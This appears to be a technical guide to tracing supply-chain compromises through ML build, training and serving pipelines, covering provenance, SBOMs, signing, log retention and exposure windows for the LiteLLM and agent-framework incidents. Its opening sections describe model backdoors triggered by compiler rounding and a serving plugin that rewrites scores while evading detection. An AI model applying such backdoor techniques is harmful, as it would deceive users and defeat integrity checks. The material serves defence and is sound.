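A clean compiler can still produce a backdoored program if someone has prepared the model for it. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and compilers often change the order to save time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built models that amplify these differences. Before compilation, the trigger did nothing and four backdoor detectors found no problem. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time. Clifford and colleagues mention earlier research that did something similar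 with quantization, the conversion step that `sorter` uses.

This matters when `sorter`'s pretrained model is in doubt, because testing the model before conversion does not show that the converted file is safe. Chen and colleagues also found "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had prepared for the attack. They searched for inputs on which a model was almost undecided between two answers, so that a rounding difference could change the result. Such triggers are a reliability problem, but much weaker evidence of danger than a backdoor that an attacker designed.

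### Changing answers during serving

A library in the serving container can change what users receive without altering the model. Rahaman and colleagues, who call the result a "clean model, dirty system", describe a malicious plugin for TensorRT, NVIDIA's engine for running trained models. A small detector checks each input for a trigger. When it finds one, the plugin changes the scores the model has computed so that the attacker's choice scores highest.

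The weights on disk still match their digest, and the same file behaves normally on a clean server. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) criticize current checks more broadly for verifying the model file but not the rest of the software that runs it. Monitoring the engine may not help either. Rahaman and colleagues tried to detect their malware from summaries of timing and internal activity, but the detector did no better than guessing.

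LiteLLM is a gateway, so a malicious version could do this even more easily. It could rewrite requests or answers, including for a company that has no models of its own. The published descriptions of the March and October malware do not mention such rewriting.

Replacing the library and restarting every affected process stops this kind of tampering, but the wrong answers may already have spread. If the shop used `sorter`'s output to label messages for training its next model, the errors could now be in that model's weights.

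### Whether this has happened

The published analyses of the PyTorch, Trivy and LiteLLM attacks and the papers discussed here describe no real case in which a compromised library put a backdoor into a model's weights. Other malware aimed at AI developers has also targeted credentials. SC Media's *PyPI repositories targeted by malicious 'Chimera-Sandbox Extensions'* describes a 2025 package that tried to steal cloud tokens and secrets from CI/CD systems.

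The closest thing to a counterexample is in a 2025 survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*. It reports that the security company Protect AI confirmed backdoored models on public hubs, with hidden branches added when the models were exported to a standard format. The people who uploaded these models could have added the branches deliberately, so such cases do not show that a malicious library altered an honest developer's work.

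Attackers have good reason to prefer stealing credentials, because they can use or sell them at once. A backdoor is useful only if they can later give the model the trigger. But the lack of known backdoor cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests and people investigating stolen credentials may never examine the weights. The shop should deal with the credentials first and treat the affected models as suspect until it has worked out what the library could reach.

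| Where the library ran | What it may have harmed | Does removing the library end the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: someone installed the wheel, but its code never ran | Nothing yet | Yes, if the shop can establish that the code never ran |
| A build or test job, or an engineer's laptop | Credentials, anything they give access to, and any files the job produced | No. Stolen credentials work until someone revokes them, and a separate backdoor can remain on the machine |
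| A machine that can write to stored models | The saved weights, as well as credentials | No. An altered file stays altered, though an earlier digest can expose the change |
| The training job | The weights and every model derived from them, as well as credentials | No. The change is in the saved weights |
| The conversion job | The converted model, possibly the original weights, and credentials | No. The shop has to convert trustworthy weights again with a clean tool |
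| The serving container | Answers, the data in users' requests, and the pod's credentials | Only the tampering with answers, once every affected process has restarted. Stolen data and earlier wrong answers remain |

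## The records to keep: provenance, component lists and CI/CD logs

Suppose `sorter`'s training job loaded `unzipper` 1.0.7, but the serving image never contained it. A scan of the serving image would find nothing, and the weights file has no package list to scan. The shop could still trace the problem through a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components inside an artifact, or a provenance record, which lists what went into making an artifact and identifies the platform that made it. A correct SBOM for the weights would omit `unzipper` because it isn't inside them, but their provenance record should include it because it was used to make them.

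The shop will usually need both the provenance and the SBOM. The provenance of the weights may stop at the digest of the training image, in which case the shop needs that image's SBOM to find `unzipper`. Other records fill gaps these two leave.

| Record | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Which platform made this artifact, and from what? | Often, packages that the build's own commands downloaded |
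| SBOM | Which components are in this artifact? | Tools and libraries that ran during the build and left no files behind |
| PyPI attestation | Which repository and workflow published this package file? | What the package depends on, and which index delivered it |
| Lockfile | Which exact packages should a build install? | Whether a particular build obeyed it |
| Job log | What did the job do, and when? | Anything its commands did not print |
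| Model signature | Are these the files that the signer signed? | How the signer trained the model |

### A provenance record, field by field

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, and it includes a format for provenance. The current version is 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). Its main addition is a set of levels for managing source code. The provenance format kept its old label, `provenance/v1` (VirtusLab, *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations*), so a search of stored records for "v1.2" would miss provenance in this format.

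SLSA defines a build as any process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts, so training runs and model conversions both count as builds. The invented record below covers a simpler case, `sorter`'s training image.

| Field | Value in the example | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | `sorter-train`, digest `9f2c…` | The artifact the build produced |
| `buildType` | `shop-ci/container-build/v1` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters |
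| `externalParameters` | Repository `shop/sorter`, branch `main`, file `train.Dockerfile` | What the person or trigger that started the build asked for |
| `internalParameters` | Runner setup `linux-2026-05` | Settings the platform chose |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Commit `4e1b…`, base image `c07a…` | The exact artifacts the build used |
| `builder` | `shop-ci/hosted-runners` | The platform that ran the build, which the reader has to trust |
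| `metadata` | Run 8841, 2 June 2026, 09:14 to 09:31 UTC | The run's identifier and times |
| `byproducts` | Job log, digest `51de…` | Other files that may help an investigator |

The external parameters and the resolved dependencies overlap on purpose. The external parameters record the requested branch, `main`, which moves every time an engineer adds a commit, so the resolved dependencies record the commit it pointed to at the time, `4e1b…`. Similarly, the request for a base image may contain a tag, while the resolved entry contains a digest.

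The fields that matter most in an investigation are largely optional. Even the lowest level of SLSA provenance must identify its subject by digest and give the build type, external parameters and builder. But the specification doesn't require the run identifier, start and finish times, internal parameters or byproducts. A team that expects to search its records by time has to check that its build platform records the start and finish times.

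### How complete the dependency list has to be

The example has a gap. `train.Dockerfile` runs `pip install`, which downloads `loader` and `unzipper`, and neither package is in `resolvedDependencies`.

The specification recommends listing files that are downloaded during the build. For example, if a build script downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive, the record should list both files. However, the specification describes completeness as "best effort", even at its highest build level, so a record that omits `unzipper` can still satisfy every formal requirement. Finding the malicious wheel's digest in a provenance record is therefore good evidence that the build used the wheel, but a missing digest is only weak evidence that it didn't.

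The omission follows from how SLSA makes provenance trustworthy. The record comes from the platform's control plane, which starts and supervises builds and which the build's own commands should not be able to alter. The control plane has a record of the commit and base image it fetched, but may have none of what pip downloaded later inside the build. SLSA describes its provenance as coarse in practice for this reason. An entry also doesn't need to contain a version or an address, so a record may include a wheel's digest without the word `unzipper`.

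SLSA grades builds from L0 to L3.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A provenance record, possibly incomplete and unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| L2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | Changes to the artifact or record after the build |
| L3 | A hardened platform that keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from build commands | Tampering during the build, by other builds or by people with stolen credentials |

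A higher SLSA level makes the record harder to forge but adds little to the list of packages. The exception is that the external parameters must be complete at L3. A level doesn't carry over to dependencies, so an L3 image can contain packages with no provenance. SLSA's early drafts had a fourth level that required every dependency to be listed and allowed no unlisted downloads. The SLSA project is considering something similar for a future L4.

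Cached layers are also hard to trace, because SLSA provenance doesn't directly record a build's exchanges with the platform's cache. If the training image reuses an affected layer, the image's own record may not show it, so the shop also needs the record of the job that created the layer.

The higher SLSA levels are hard to meet when training models. L2 requires a hosted platform, so a run that an engineer starts on a workstation reaches L1 at most. L3 requires a fresh environment for every build, but many teams train on their own GPU machines and leave them running between jobs. If such a machine generates its own provenance, it must meet SLSA's requirements for key storage and isolation. A small team may reasonably settle for L1 records of its training runs, which are much better for tracing than no records, as long as it remembers that they are easy to forge.

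A proposed addition to SLSA deals with the missing packages more directly. Under the draft Dependency track, a platform that admits outside packages, such as a company's own package mirror, would write one record for each package it takes in. SLSA sets out the fields in a working draft. For `unzipper` 1.0.7 they would include:

- the digest of the admitted file
- the registry it came from, with the package's name and version there
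- the time it arrived
- the digest of `loader`, the package that brought it in

In the `torchtriton` case, the registry field would have shown PyPI where a PyTorch user expected PyTorch's own index. The list of parents would help the shop explain how it got a package it never requested. These records show when a package entered the company, but the shop would still need to connect the package to individual builds.

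The draft has three levels, and SLSA lists it as a work in progress. Its verification steps refer to a `sourceMirror` field that the schema doesn't define. An organization can already save the same facts from its mirror, because the draft's lowest level allows unsigned records.

### Signatures and the public log

Anyone who can edit an unsigned record can falsify it. Signed provenance usually has three layers, which Gan and Ghodsi describe for the signing system Sigstore. The innermost layer is a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for describing the steps of a software supply chain. The statement contains the subjects with their digests, a label for the type of claim, and the claim itself, which for provenance is the fields above. A signed envelope in the DSSE format wraps this statement. The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a reader needs to check the signature, such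 as certificates.

A permanent signing key would be one more secret for malware to steal from a CI environment. Sigstore avoids this with keys that exist only briefly:

1. The CI platform gives the job a token that identifies it, for example as the release workflow of `shop/sorter`.
2. The job creates a new key pair and exchanges the token for a certificate that ties the key to that identity.
3. The job signs the statement and throws the private key away.
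4. Sigstore enters the signature in Rekor, a public log.

A reader then checks that the expected workflow signed the record, and doesn't have to find and trust a particular key. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) says this design makes keys easier to manage and signatures easier to audit. If an attacker signs something in a company's name, the company can spot the signature in the public log. But a company may not want the names of its private repositories to appear there. SLSA recommends such logs, but accepts a time-stamping service when the information shouldn't be public.

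A valid signature shows who signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cautions that the signature does not show that the statement is complete or true, and malicious releases can carry valid signatures. The paper also notes that the envelope does not stop someone from deleting the record.

### What package publishers provide

The shop can write provenance for its own builds, but it depends on publishers for the provenance of PyPI packages. Since November 2024, PyPI has accepted attestations that connect a package file to the repository, workflow and commit that produced it. PyPI checks each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail (PyPI, 2024). It had found that many of the older PGP signatures on its files could not be verified, and Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) notes that PyPI had already disabled them.

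According to Sigstore, a project gets attestations by default if it uses Trusted Publishing and the official GitHub publishing step.

In late 2024, attackers compromised the PyPI project of Ultralytics, which makes AI image-recognition software. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could audit the malicious activity during and after the attack because the project used Trusted Publishing and attestations. The post also announces that Google's package database, deps.dev, now displays PyPI attestations, so investigators can look them up there.

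A PyPI attestation identifies the publisher of a file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) distinguishes the publisher from the registry that delivered the file, whose identity most package ecosystems do not sign. An attestation on PyTorch's genuine dependency would not have shown that pip had fetched a different file from a different index. An attestation also doesn't list the package's own dependencies, so the shop could verify `loader` without learning anything about `unzipper`.

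### Lockfiles and installation reports

A lockfile lists the exact packages that a build should install, including transitive dependencies. Python's standard format, `pylock.toml`, can record each file's digest and the publisher from its attestation. In an example from snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, the entry for `packaging` 26.0 gives GitHub as the platform, `pypa/packaging` as the repository and `publish.yml` as the workflow.

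Publisher details in a lockfile can reveal some malicious releases before anyone issues a warning. If an update drops a package's publisher details or changes them to something unfamiliar, an attacker may have bypassed the project's release workflow. This check would not have worked for LiteLLM in March 2026, because the project had not yet adopted Trusted Publishers and so had no publisher details to check.

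A lockfile is useful for tracing mainly because the source repository keeps its history. The shop can use the commit in a provenance record to find the lockfile as it was when the build started. But a lockfile specifies what a build should install, and the build can install something else. An engineer may have left an extra `pip install` line in the Dockerfile, or a setup script may download files on its own.

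The installer's own record is better evidence of what happened during installation. With its `--report` option, pip writes a file that lists each package it installed, the address the package came from and normally the digest of the package file. This would identify a package from the wrong index, which `pip freeze` cannot do. Producing the report takes one extra command-line option, and few records are as useful for so little effort. The build has to copy the report off the runner before the job ends.

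### Container builds and component lists

Docker's build engine, BuildKit, can attach provenance to an image at two levels of detail. The lower level, `min`, records the build's times, its platform and the base images it used, with their digests. The higher level, `max`, adds the Dockerfile, the full sequence of build steps and the values of build arguments. With `max`, an investigator can see that a particular step ran an unpinned `pip install`, even if the Dockerfile is no longer in the repository. But some teams pass passwords as build arguments, and `max` copies those passwords into a record that is distributed with the image.

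Neither provenance level lists the packages that pip fetched during that step. BuildKit records the images and sources it downloads itself, but it treats a `RUN pip install` line as an ordinary command with network access. The higher level therefore doesn't replace an installation report or an SBOM.

SBOMs come mainly in two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both list components by name and version, often with digests. After a warning about a compromised package, the quickest way for a team to find the images that contain it is to search by name through saved SBOMs, provided the team has kept one for every image.

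Some tools produce a component list by reading the lockfile, which records what should be in the image. Others scan the finished image and list what they can detect, so they miss a library that ran only in an earlier build stage. BuildKit can generate these lists as SBOMs, but it scans only the final stage unless a team turns on scanning for earlier ones.

### Records for models

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes how CycloneDX's ML-BOM and SPDX's AI profiles extend the component list to models, datasets, frameworks and configurations. A bill of materials for `sorter`'s model could therefore include the pretrained model, the labelled messages and the training framework.

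This blurs the line between contents and provenance, since a training framework isn't inside the weights. An ML-BOM is also only as reliable as the information used to make it. An engineer who fills it in by hand will write "PyTorch" but probably won't list `unzipper`. Koch mentions one tool, kBs-aibom, that generates lists from running systems, including training jobs. It marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved, and points to the evidence. Those marks would help the shop decide whether a package is missing from the list because the training run didn't use it or because nobody checked.

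To trace a library from training to a deployed model, the shop needs a chain of provenance records joined by digests:

| Output | Inputs to record |
|---|---|
| Training image | Source commit, base image, installed packages |
| Saved weights | Training image, pretrained model, labelled messages, training settings |
| Converted model | Saved weights, image of the conversion tool |
| Serving image | Source commit, base image, installed packages, converted model |

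When one step's output is another step's input, the table lists it with the same digest in both places. Starting from `unzipper` in the training image, the shop can follow the digests down the table to the serving image. Without the digest of the saved weights, the trace stops at the conversion step, however good the other records are.

Training jobs often install more packages when they start, so the image's SBOM is out of date before training begins. The job should therefore save a package list from inside its running environment. Malware in that environment could falsify the list, so a copy of the package mirror's download log is a useful check.

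Model signing lets users detect changes to the finished files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a tool that computes a digest for every file in a model's directory, including the tokenizer and configuration, and signs the whole list, either through Sigstore or with an ordinary key. The signature doesn't describe the training run, and a quantized copy needs its own signature because its files differ from the originals.

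If the training process may be compromised, it matters where the model is signed. Gan and Ghodsi's *Sentry* signs models on the graphics processor, which computes the digest up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor, but it copies the private key into the graphics processor's memory. Their threat model assumes that the signing machine is secure, which is not true if the training job has loaded a malicious library. Signing the saved file in a separate job prevents the library from accessing the key, though that job would still sign weights that the library had already altered.

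The same system can also compute a digest for each layer of a model. If a team fine-tunes only the last few layers and freezes the rest, the digests would reveal an unexpected change in the frozen layers. They can't show whether changes in the fine-tuned layers came from legitimate training or tampering.

### How many packages and models have these records

Adoption is growing but low. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads in the past year included an attestation. More than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing, which accounted for over 20% of file uploads.

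*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) counted packages instead, checking the newest file of each one on PyPI and on the main registries for Rust, JavaScript and Ruby. Between 2.0% and 6.6% had an attestation, depending on the registry. Only 1,799 Ruby packages had one. These figures are consistent with PyPI's higher ones because PyPI counts uploads. A project that publishes every week adds 52 uploads a year to PyPI's count and an abandoned project adds none, but the paper counts each as one package. For the shop, the lower figures are a better guide to the old, rarely updated packages at the bottom of its dependency tree.

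The same study found that 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid link to a source repository. LiteLLM compared its own releases with their source, but an investigator can't easily do that for these packages.

For models, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated 97,940 bills of materials from public repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Their completeness averaged 54.31 out of 100. Metadata and model cards, the pages on which publishers describe their models, were the weakest areas. The study measured how much a tool could extract from what publishers had written. It did not count how many publishers supply a bill of materials or a signature themselves, and there could be far fewer of them than the score suggests.

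The shop will therefore have to create most of its own evidence. If the publisher never made a training record for the pretrained model, the shop can't obtain one, but it can record exactly which file it downloaded and when.

### What to save from each job

| Event | Records to save |
|---|---|
| Any job that installs packages, including a failed test | Installation report, full log, start and end times, names of the credentials it could read |
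| Image build | Provenance, image digest, an SBOM for every stage |
| Training run | The digests in the chain above, training settings, packages in the running environment |
| Conversion | Digests of the model before and after, digest of the tool's image |
| Deployment | Digests of the image and model, times at which pods started and stopped |
| Installation on a laptop | Download log of the company's package mirror |

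The table includes failed jobs because a provenance record describes an output, and a test job that stopped halfway has no output. Its log and installation report may be the only evidence that it installed the package.

Job logs also contain details that no one thought to put in a structured record. Boost Security's investigation of the LiteLLM theft depended on public CI logs, which showed which version of Trivy each sampled run received. If a provenance record contains the run identifier, the shop can find the matching log quickly. The shop can then use a digest of the log in `byproducts` to check whether someone has edited it.

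Installations on laptops are harder to trace because engineers rarely keep a record of the packages they try. A company mirror helps if the engineers' tools are set up to use it. AI coding agents can also leave evidence, because many of the programs that run them save a transcript that includes every command. Kainan and Hershman propose signing these transcripts and linking them to the commit the agent produced, but they report no results from using this design. Even an unsigned transcript could show that an agent ran `pip install litellm` on an engineer's machine at 11:05 on 24 March.

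### Where to store the records, and for how long

An attacker who controls a CI account can often delete its logs. On GitHub, anyone with write access to a repository can delete the logs of its workflow runs. This is a realistic risk because the attacker in the March LiteLLM compromise used a maintainer's account to close the public warning.

Copies should therefore go to a different account, with different administrators and login credentials. CI jobs should be able to add records there but not change or delete them. The large cloud providers sell storage with a retention lock, and the strictest form prevents even an administrator from deleting or overwriting a file until the lock expires. These measures protect old records from an attacker who arrives later, but an attacker who is already inside a CI job can still send false ones.

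The runner should send its log to a central archive while the job is running. If it sends everything at the end, the evidence can be lost when a crash or malware stops the job. Access to the archive should also be restricted, because logs sometimes contain secrets by accident and a large collection of them would be valuable to a thief.

Default retention periods are too short for this purpose. GitHub keeps workflow logs for 90 days by default, and private repositories can extend that to 400 days. Jenkins, a CI system that organisations run themselves, keeps logs until someone deletes them or sets a limit, so they may last for years or be lost when a disk fills up.

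Under GitHub's default 90-day limit, logs from 24 March 2026, the day of the first LiteLLM compromise, expired on 22 June. Hudson Rock and CloudSEK published their analyses of the stolen data in August. A company that learned from those analyses that its runners had leaked secrets would have had no logs left from 24 March unless it had saved copies.

Models can outlive the software that trained them by years, so no fixed retention period suits every record. Small structured records, such as provenance, SBOMs, installation reports and digests, take up little space. A team should keep them until it has retired every image and model that descends from the job, and for at least a year after that in case of late discoveries. Full logs are bulkier and more sensitive, and two years is a reasonable compromise for a team that can't keep them that long.

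The shop should also keep the wheels themselves, which a company mirror can do automatically. PyPI removes files once it confirms they are malicious, and a later warning may give the digest of a program inside the package, as PyTorch's did. A shop that still has the original wheel can unpack it in isolation and compute any digest it needs.

Teams often discover that a link is missing from their records only when they try to use them. To check for this, a team can pick one running `sorter` pod and try to list the packages that were present when its model was trained, without asking the engineer who built it.

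## Turning a security advisory into search terms and a time window

A security advisory, which is a public notice about a flaw or malicious code in software, often appears after the malicious file has left the package index. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. Both were gone from PyPI by 21:30 UTC. The security company Wiz published its analysis at 22:03, and Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) followed at 23:05.

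A team that uses the package should first stop the automatic deletion of logs and block the named versions on the company's package mirror, which may still be serving them. It should move the mirror's copy of the malicious file to isolated storage rather than delete it. The team then needs a list of search terms and a period to search, and should be able to produce both within an hour.

### What to copy from the advisory

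The details are usually scattered over several accounts. For `agent-framework`, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) gives the upload times and file names from Wiz. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) adds how long each version lasted, and IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* describes the network traffic.

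| What to write down | `agent-framework` | Where to search for it |
|---|---|---|
| Package name and every malicious version | `agent-framework` 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | SBOMs, lockfiles, installation reports, job logs |
| Last clean version | 1.26.0 | The same records |
| Digest of every wheel and source archive | From an advisory or a saved copy | Installation reports, lockfiles, the mirror |
| Image digest behind each tag | None, since the reports describe only PyPI packages | Registries, image caches, deployment records |
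| Upload and removal times in UTC | 1.26.1: 20:35 to about 21:06. 1.26.2: 21:08 to about 21:16 | Job start and end times |
| Files left on disk | `agent_framework_meta.pth` (1.26.1), `af_runtime_diag.pth` (1.26.2) | Image layers, machines, package caches |
| Network traces | One address at webhook.site, and the user agent `runtime-diagnostics/1` | Proxy and firewall logs |

The search terms for one release can include several digests. For example, LiteLLM 1.82.8 was on PyPI as both a wheel and a source archive, which have different digests. The team should also note which file each digest belongs to.

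Times need converting to the logs' time zone before a search by date. The upload at 20:35 UTC on 17 November happened at 05:35 on 18 November in Tokyo, so searching logs kept in Tokyo time for jobs on the 17th would find no affected jobs. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* recommends checking CI logs for both days, which avoids this problem.

The network address is of limited use as a search term because developers also use webhook.site to receive test requests, so a connection to that domain may be innocent. The full address would distinguish the malware's requests from innocent ones, but the malware used HTTPS, which encrypts everything after the domain name. An ordinary firewall log therefore won't contain the full address or the user agent, though a proxy that decrypts traffic might.

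Related packages belong on the list too. Datadog Security Labs connects the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 to malicious versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 of `telnyx`, a telephone-services library. These versions were published three days later and, according to PyPI, were available for 3 hours 42 minutes, so they need a separate time window.

### Why a version number is weak evidence

Most teams will reasonably search for the version number first, but its format varies between records. LiteLLM offers community-written scripts that search GitHub and GitLab job logs for the package name, a single hyphen or equals sign, and then the number. They find `litellm-1.82.8`, which pip prints, but miss `litellm==1.82.8`, which the installer uv prints. This could matter a lot, because FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 8,901 downloads of 1.82.8 by uv in the first 46 minutes.

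Some logs omit the version. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the transcript of an engineer's same-day investigation, includes a download line from his code editor's log that gave only the package's name and size, 14.9 MiB. Names can also vary because Python's packaging tools turn hyphens into underscores in file names, so a disk search for `agent-framework` can miss `agent_framework-1.26.1.dist-info`.

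The list of versions may also grow during the day. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public notice of that attack, originally named only 1.82.8, and an update at 12:30 UTC added 1.82.7. The team should reread the advisory every few hours and repeat the search if it has changed.

Even a correct version number doesn't always identify a file. According to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026), the firm OX Security reported that a safe version replaced `agent-framework` 1.26.1. Other accounts mention only a quarantine, and Infobae may have misread its source. If two files did share that version number, only a digest or an inspection of the package contents would distinguish them.

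### Machine-readable advisories

OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, publishes every entry in the same JSON format, so a program can compare an entry's package name and versions with thousands of stored SBOMs in minutes. Entries with the prefix PYSEC come from PyPA's advisory database, and those with the prefix MAL come from a collection of malicious packages. Each entry also lists its aliases, which lets the program match PYSEC-2026-2 with MAL-2026-2144, since both describe the LiteLLM attack.

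Schaumann (2026) reproduced the advisory PYSEC-2026-2 in full in a public mailing-list post, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. The subject line names one version, but the advisory correctly lists two. It has no field for digests and gives no upload or removal times, but it links to two of the malicious files in PyPI's file viewer. Each link contains the file's storage path, which is also part of its download address, so a team can search for that path in a mirror's log or in pip's installation report. The links cover the 1.82.7 wheel and the 1.82.8 source archive, but not the 1.82.8 wheel, which most installers would have chosen.

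The entry's description also gives the wrong trigger for the malware in 1.82.8, which ran whenever Python started, rather than only when a program imported a module from the package. A team that relied on the description might skip every machine where nothing imported LiteLLM. It is safer to search for installations first and consider later whether the code ran.

A MAL entry can include network addresses and digests, but it may be unclear which file a digest belongs to. OSV's *MAL-2026-1137* (2026) contains a SHA-256 digest beside the name of the source that reported the package, but nothing in the entry identifies it as the digest of the package file. Comparing it with the digests of stored wheels could therefore miss a compromised wheel.

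The main weakness of these entries is delay. PYSEC-2026-2 appeared at 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first malicious upload. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-607* (2026), which covers malicious releases of the package `pantheon-agents` on 8 June, is dated 1 July, 23 days later. Machine-readable entries are good for checking a large archive of records, but someone still has to read the security companies' posts on the day they appear.

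### Setting the exposure window

The exposure window opens when the attacker uploads the file. It closes at a different time for each builder, meaning each runner, laptop or other machine that installs packages, because builders get their packages from different places. For a malicious file and a builder *b*:

window for *b* = [u, max(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)]

Here u is when the file was uploaded, and each e is when one of the builder's sources stopped serving it. The sources include the index and every mirror, proxy and local cache. The window closes at the latest e. If any source still serves the file, or nobody has checked whether it does, the window is still open.

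Suppose the shop that runs `sorter` had used `agent-framework`. These times are invented except for PyPI's:

| Source | Stopped serving 1.26.2 (UTC) |
|---|---|
| PyPI | 17 November, about 21:16 |
| Company mirror | 18 November, 09:20 |
| Cache shared by the runners | 18 November, 11:45 |
| Cache on one engineer's laptop | 20 November, 08:30 |

The runners use PyPI, the mirror and the shared cache, so their window closes at 11:45 on 18 November. A search that stopped when PyPI removed the file would miss more than 14 hours of builds. The laptop's window closes nearly two days later.

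The shop should remove the file from the mirror before emptying the runners' cache. Otherwise, the next build can put the file back in the cache.

A leftover copy in a cache is not always dangerous, because pip normally won't install a version that the index no longer lists. But an offline installation can still use the copy, and so can a lockfile that gives the file's address or a saved environment that a tool reuses. In FutureSearch's transcript, the engineer found the malicious startup file in two places in uv's cache. He deleted both, then opened his code editor and reported that it had triggered the package again. It is unclear from the transcript whether that copy came from a cache or from PyPI, which may still have been serving it.

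### Two versions of agent-framework

PyPI quarantined `agent-framework` 1.26.1 after 31 minutes, but the attacker evidently could still publish, because they uploaded 1.26.2 about two minutes later. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) notes that none of the reports explain how the attacker got the right to publish.

Consider a build that installed the newest version at 21:10 and received 1.26.2. A team that had read only about 1.26.1 could check that build in four ways:

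- A search for version 1.26.1 finds nothing.
- A search for `agent_framework_meta.pth` finds nothing, because the attacker had renamed the startup file.
- The package's main initialisation file matches Microsoft's, because the attacker had restored the original.
- The build began four minutes after the quarantine, so it falls outside the window for 1.26.1.

All four results suggest a clean build, but they all depend on the same incomplete description. It is better to search for any version above 1.26.0, the last clean one, and then examine each match. Both malicious versions also sent their data to the same address, so a team with suitable network logs could have found either.

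Both malicious versions depended on the genuine `agent-framework-core` 1.26.0, so the toolkit worked as usual. The package list could also mislead someone scanning it quickly, who might see "1.26.0" beside a very similar name and stop checking.

A lockfile from before 20:35 would have kept any build that followed it on an older version, so IT-Administrator's claim that lockfiles would not have protected users is too broad. But refreshing a lockfile while a malicious version was available would have pinned that version, and later builds would have kept requesting it. The search should therefore cover lockfile changes during the window as well as builds.

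The malware read stored credentials, including those in the environments of up to 300 other processes, and asked cloud services to issue new tokens. Version 1.26.2 added requests for the tokens that GitHub gives to workflow jobs. The security company StepSecurity said in Help Net Security that it had no confirmation that any service had issued a token. The team should still record each matching job's permissions to request tokens, because a list of stored passwords and keys would leave them out.

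Microsoft closed the package's source repository during its investigation and, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, could not say at the end of November when it would reopen. Anyone comparing a suspect wheel with its source therefore needed a copy of the repository made before it closed.

### How long were the malicious LiteLLM versions available?

Accounts of the attack agree that LiteLLM 1.82.7 reached PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, but differ by more than two hours on when PyPI quarantined it and 1.82.8. LiteLLM puts the window at about 40 minutes, and SOCRadar repeats that figure. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026), repeating a record by the security company Snyk, gives about three hours.

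| Account | Quarantine, or end of audit period (UTC) | Time since 10:39 |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM and SOCRadar | About 11:19 | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | 11:25 | 46 minutes |
| PyPI | About 13:11, by adding its duration to 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Red Sky Alliance | About 13:38 | About 3 hours |
| LiteLLM's recommended audit period | 16:00 | 5 hours 21 minutes |

The two short accounts are almost certainly wrong. At 11:58, FutureSearch's engineer downloaded 1.82.8 from PyPI into an isolated container, found the malicious startup file inside, and emailed PyPI's security team. PyPI says it received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58, and quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later, at 13:10.

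FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions up to 11:25, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 in total. If the two counts are comparable, about 60% of the downloads happened after 11:25, and a search window that ended then would miss them.

PyPI runs the index, so its figure is the best estimate of when the index stopped serving the files. For searching, 10:39 to 16:00 is a better window because it also covers Snyk's later time. The extra hours only mean reading more logs, whereas with a window that ends too early, a build that took in the malware can be wrongly cleared. The window may need to be longer still if builds used mirrors or caches.

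The time window narrows down which build records to check. Whether a build was affected depends on the package versions and digests in those records. For example, Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack an explainer for identity pros* (2026) gives 10:39 to 16:00 as the period in which unpinned installations were affected, but a fresh installation from PyPI at 15:00 would almost certainly have received a clean version.

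Builds that requested one of the malicious versions by its exact number need checking whatever time they ran. FutureSearch's first notice, updated at 20:15 UTC, describes those versions as "yanked" and the quarantine as lifted. On PyPI, yanking hides a release from ordinary requests but still lets an installer fetch it when a requirement names that exact version. LiteLLM and SOCRadar describe the versions as removed, without giving the hour. If the maintainers yanked them before deleting them, an installer using a lockfile from that morning could have fetched one that evening.

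LiteLLM's search scripts need a wider window too. By default, they cover 08:00 to 12:44 on the current day, so a user has to change the date and extend the search by 27 minutes to reach PyPI's closing time. They also select jobs by start time, so they would miss a training job that began at 07:00 and installed its packages at 11:00. The search should include every job that started before the window closed and ended after it opened.

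## Finding the affected builds

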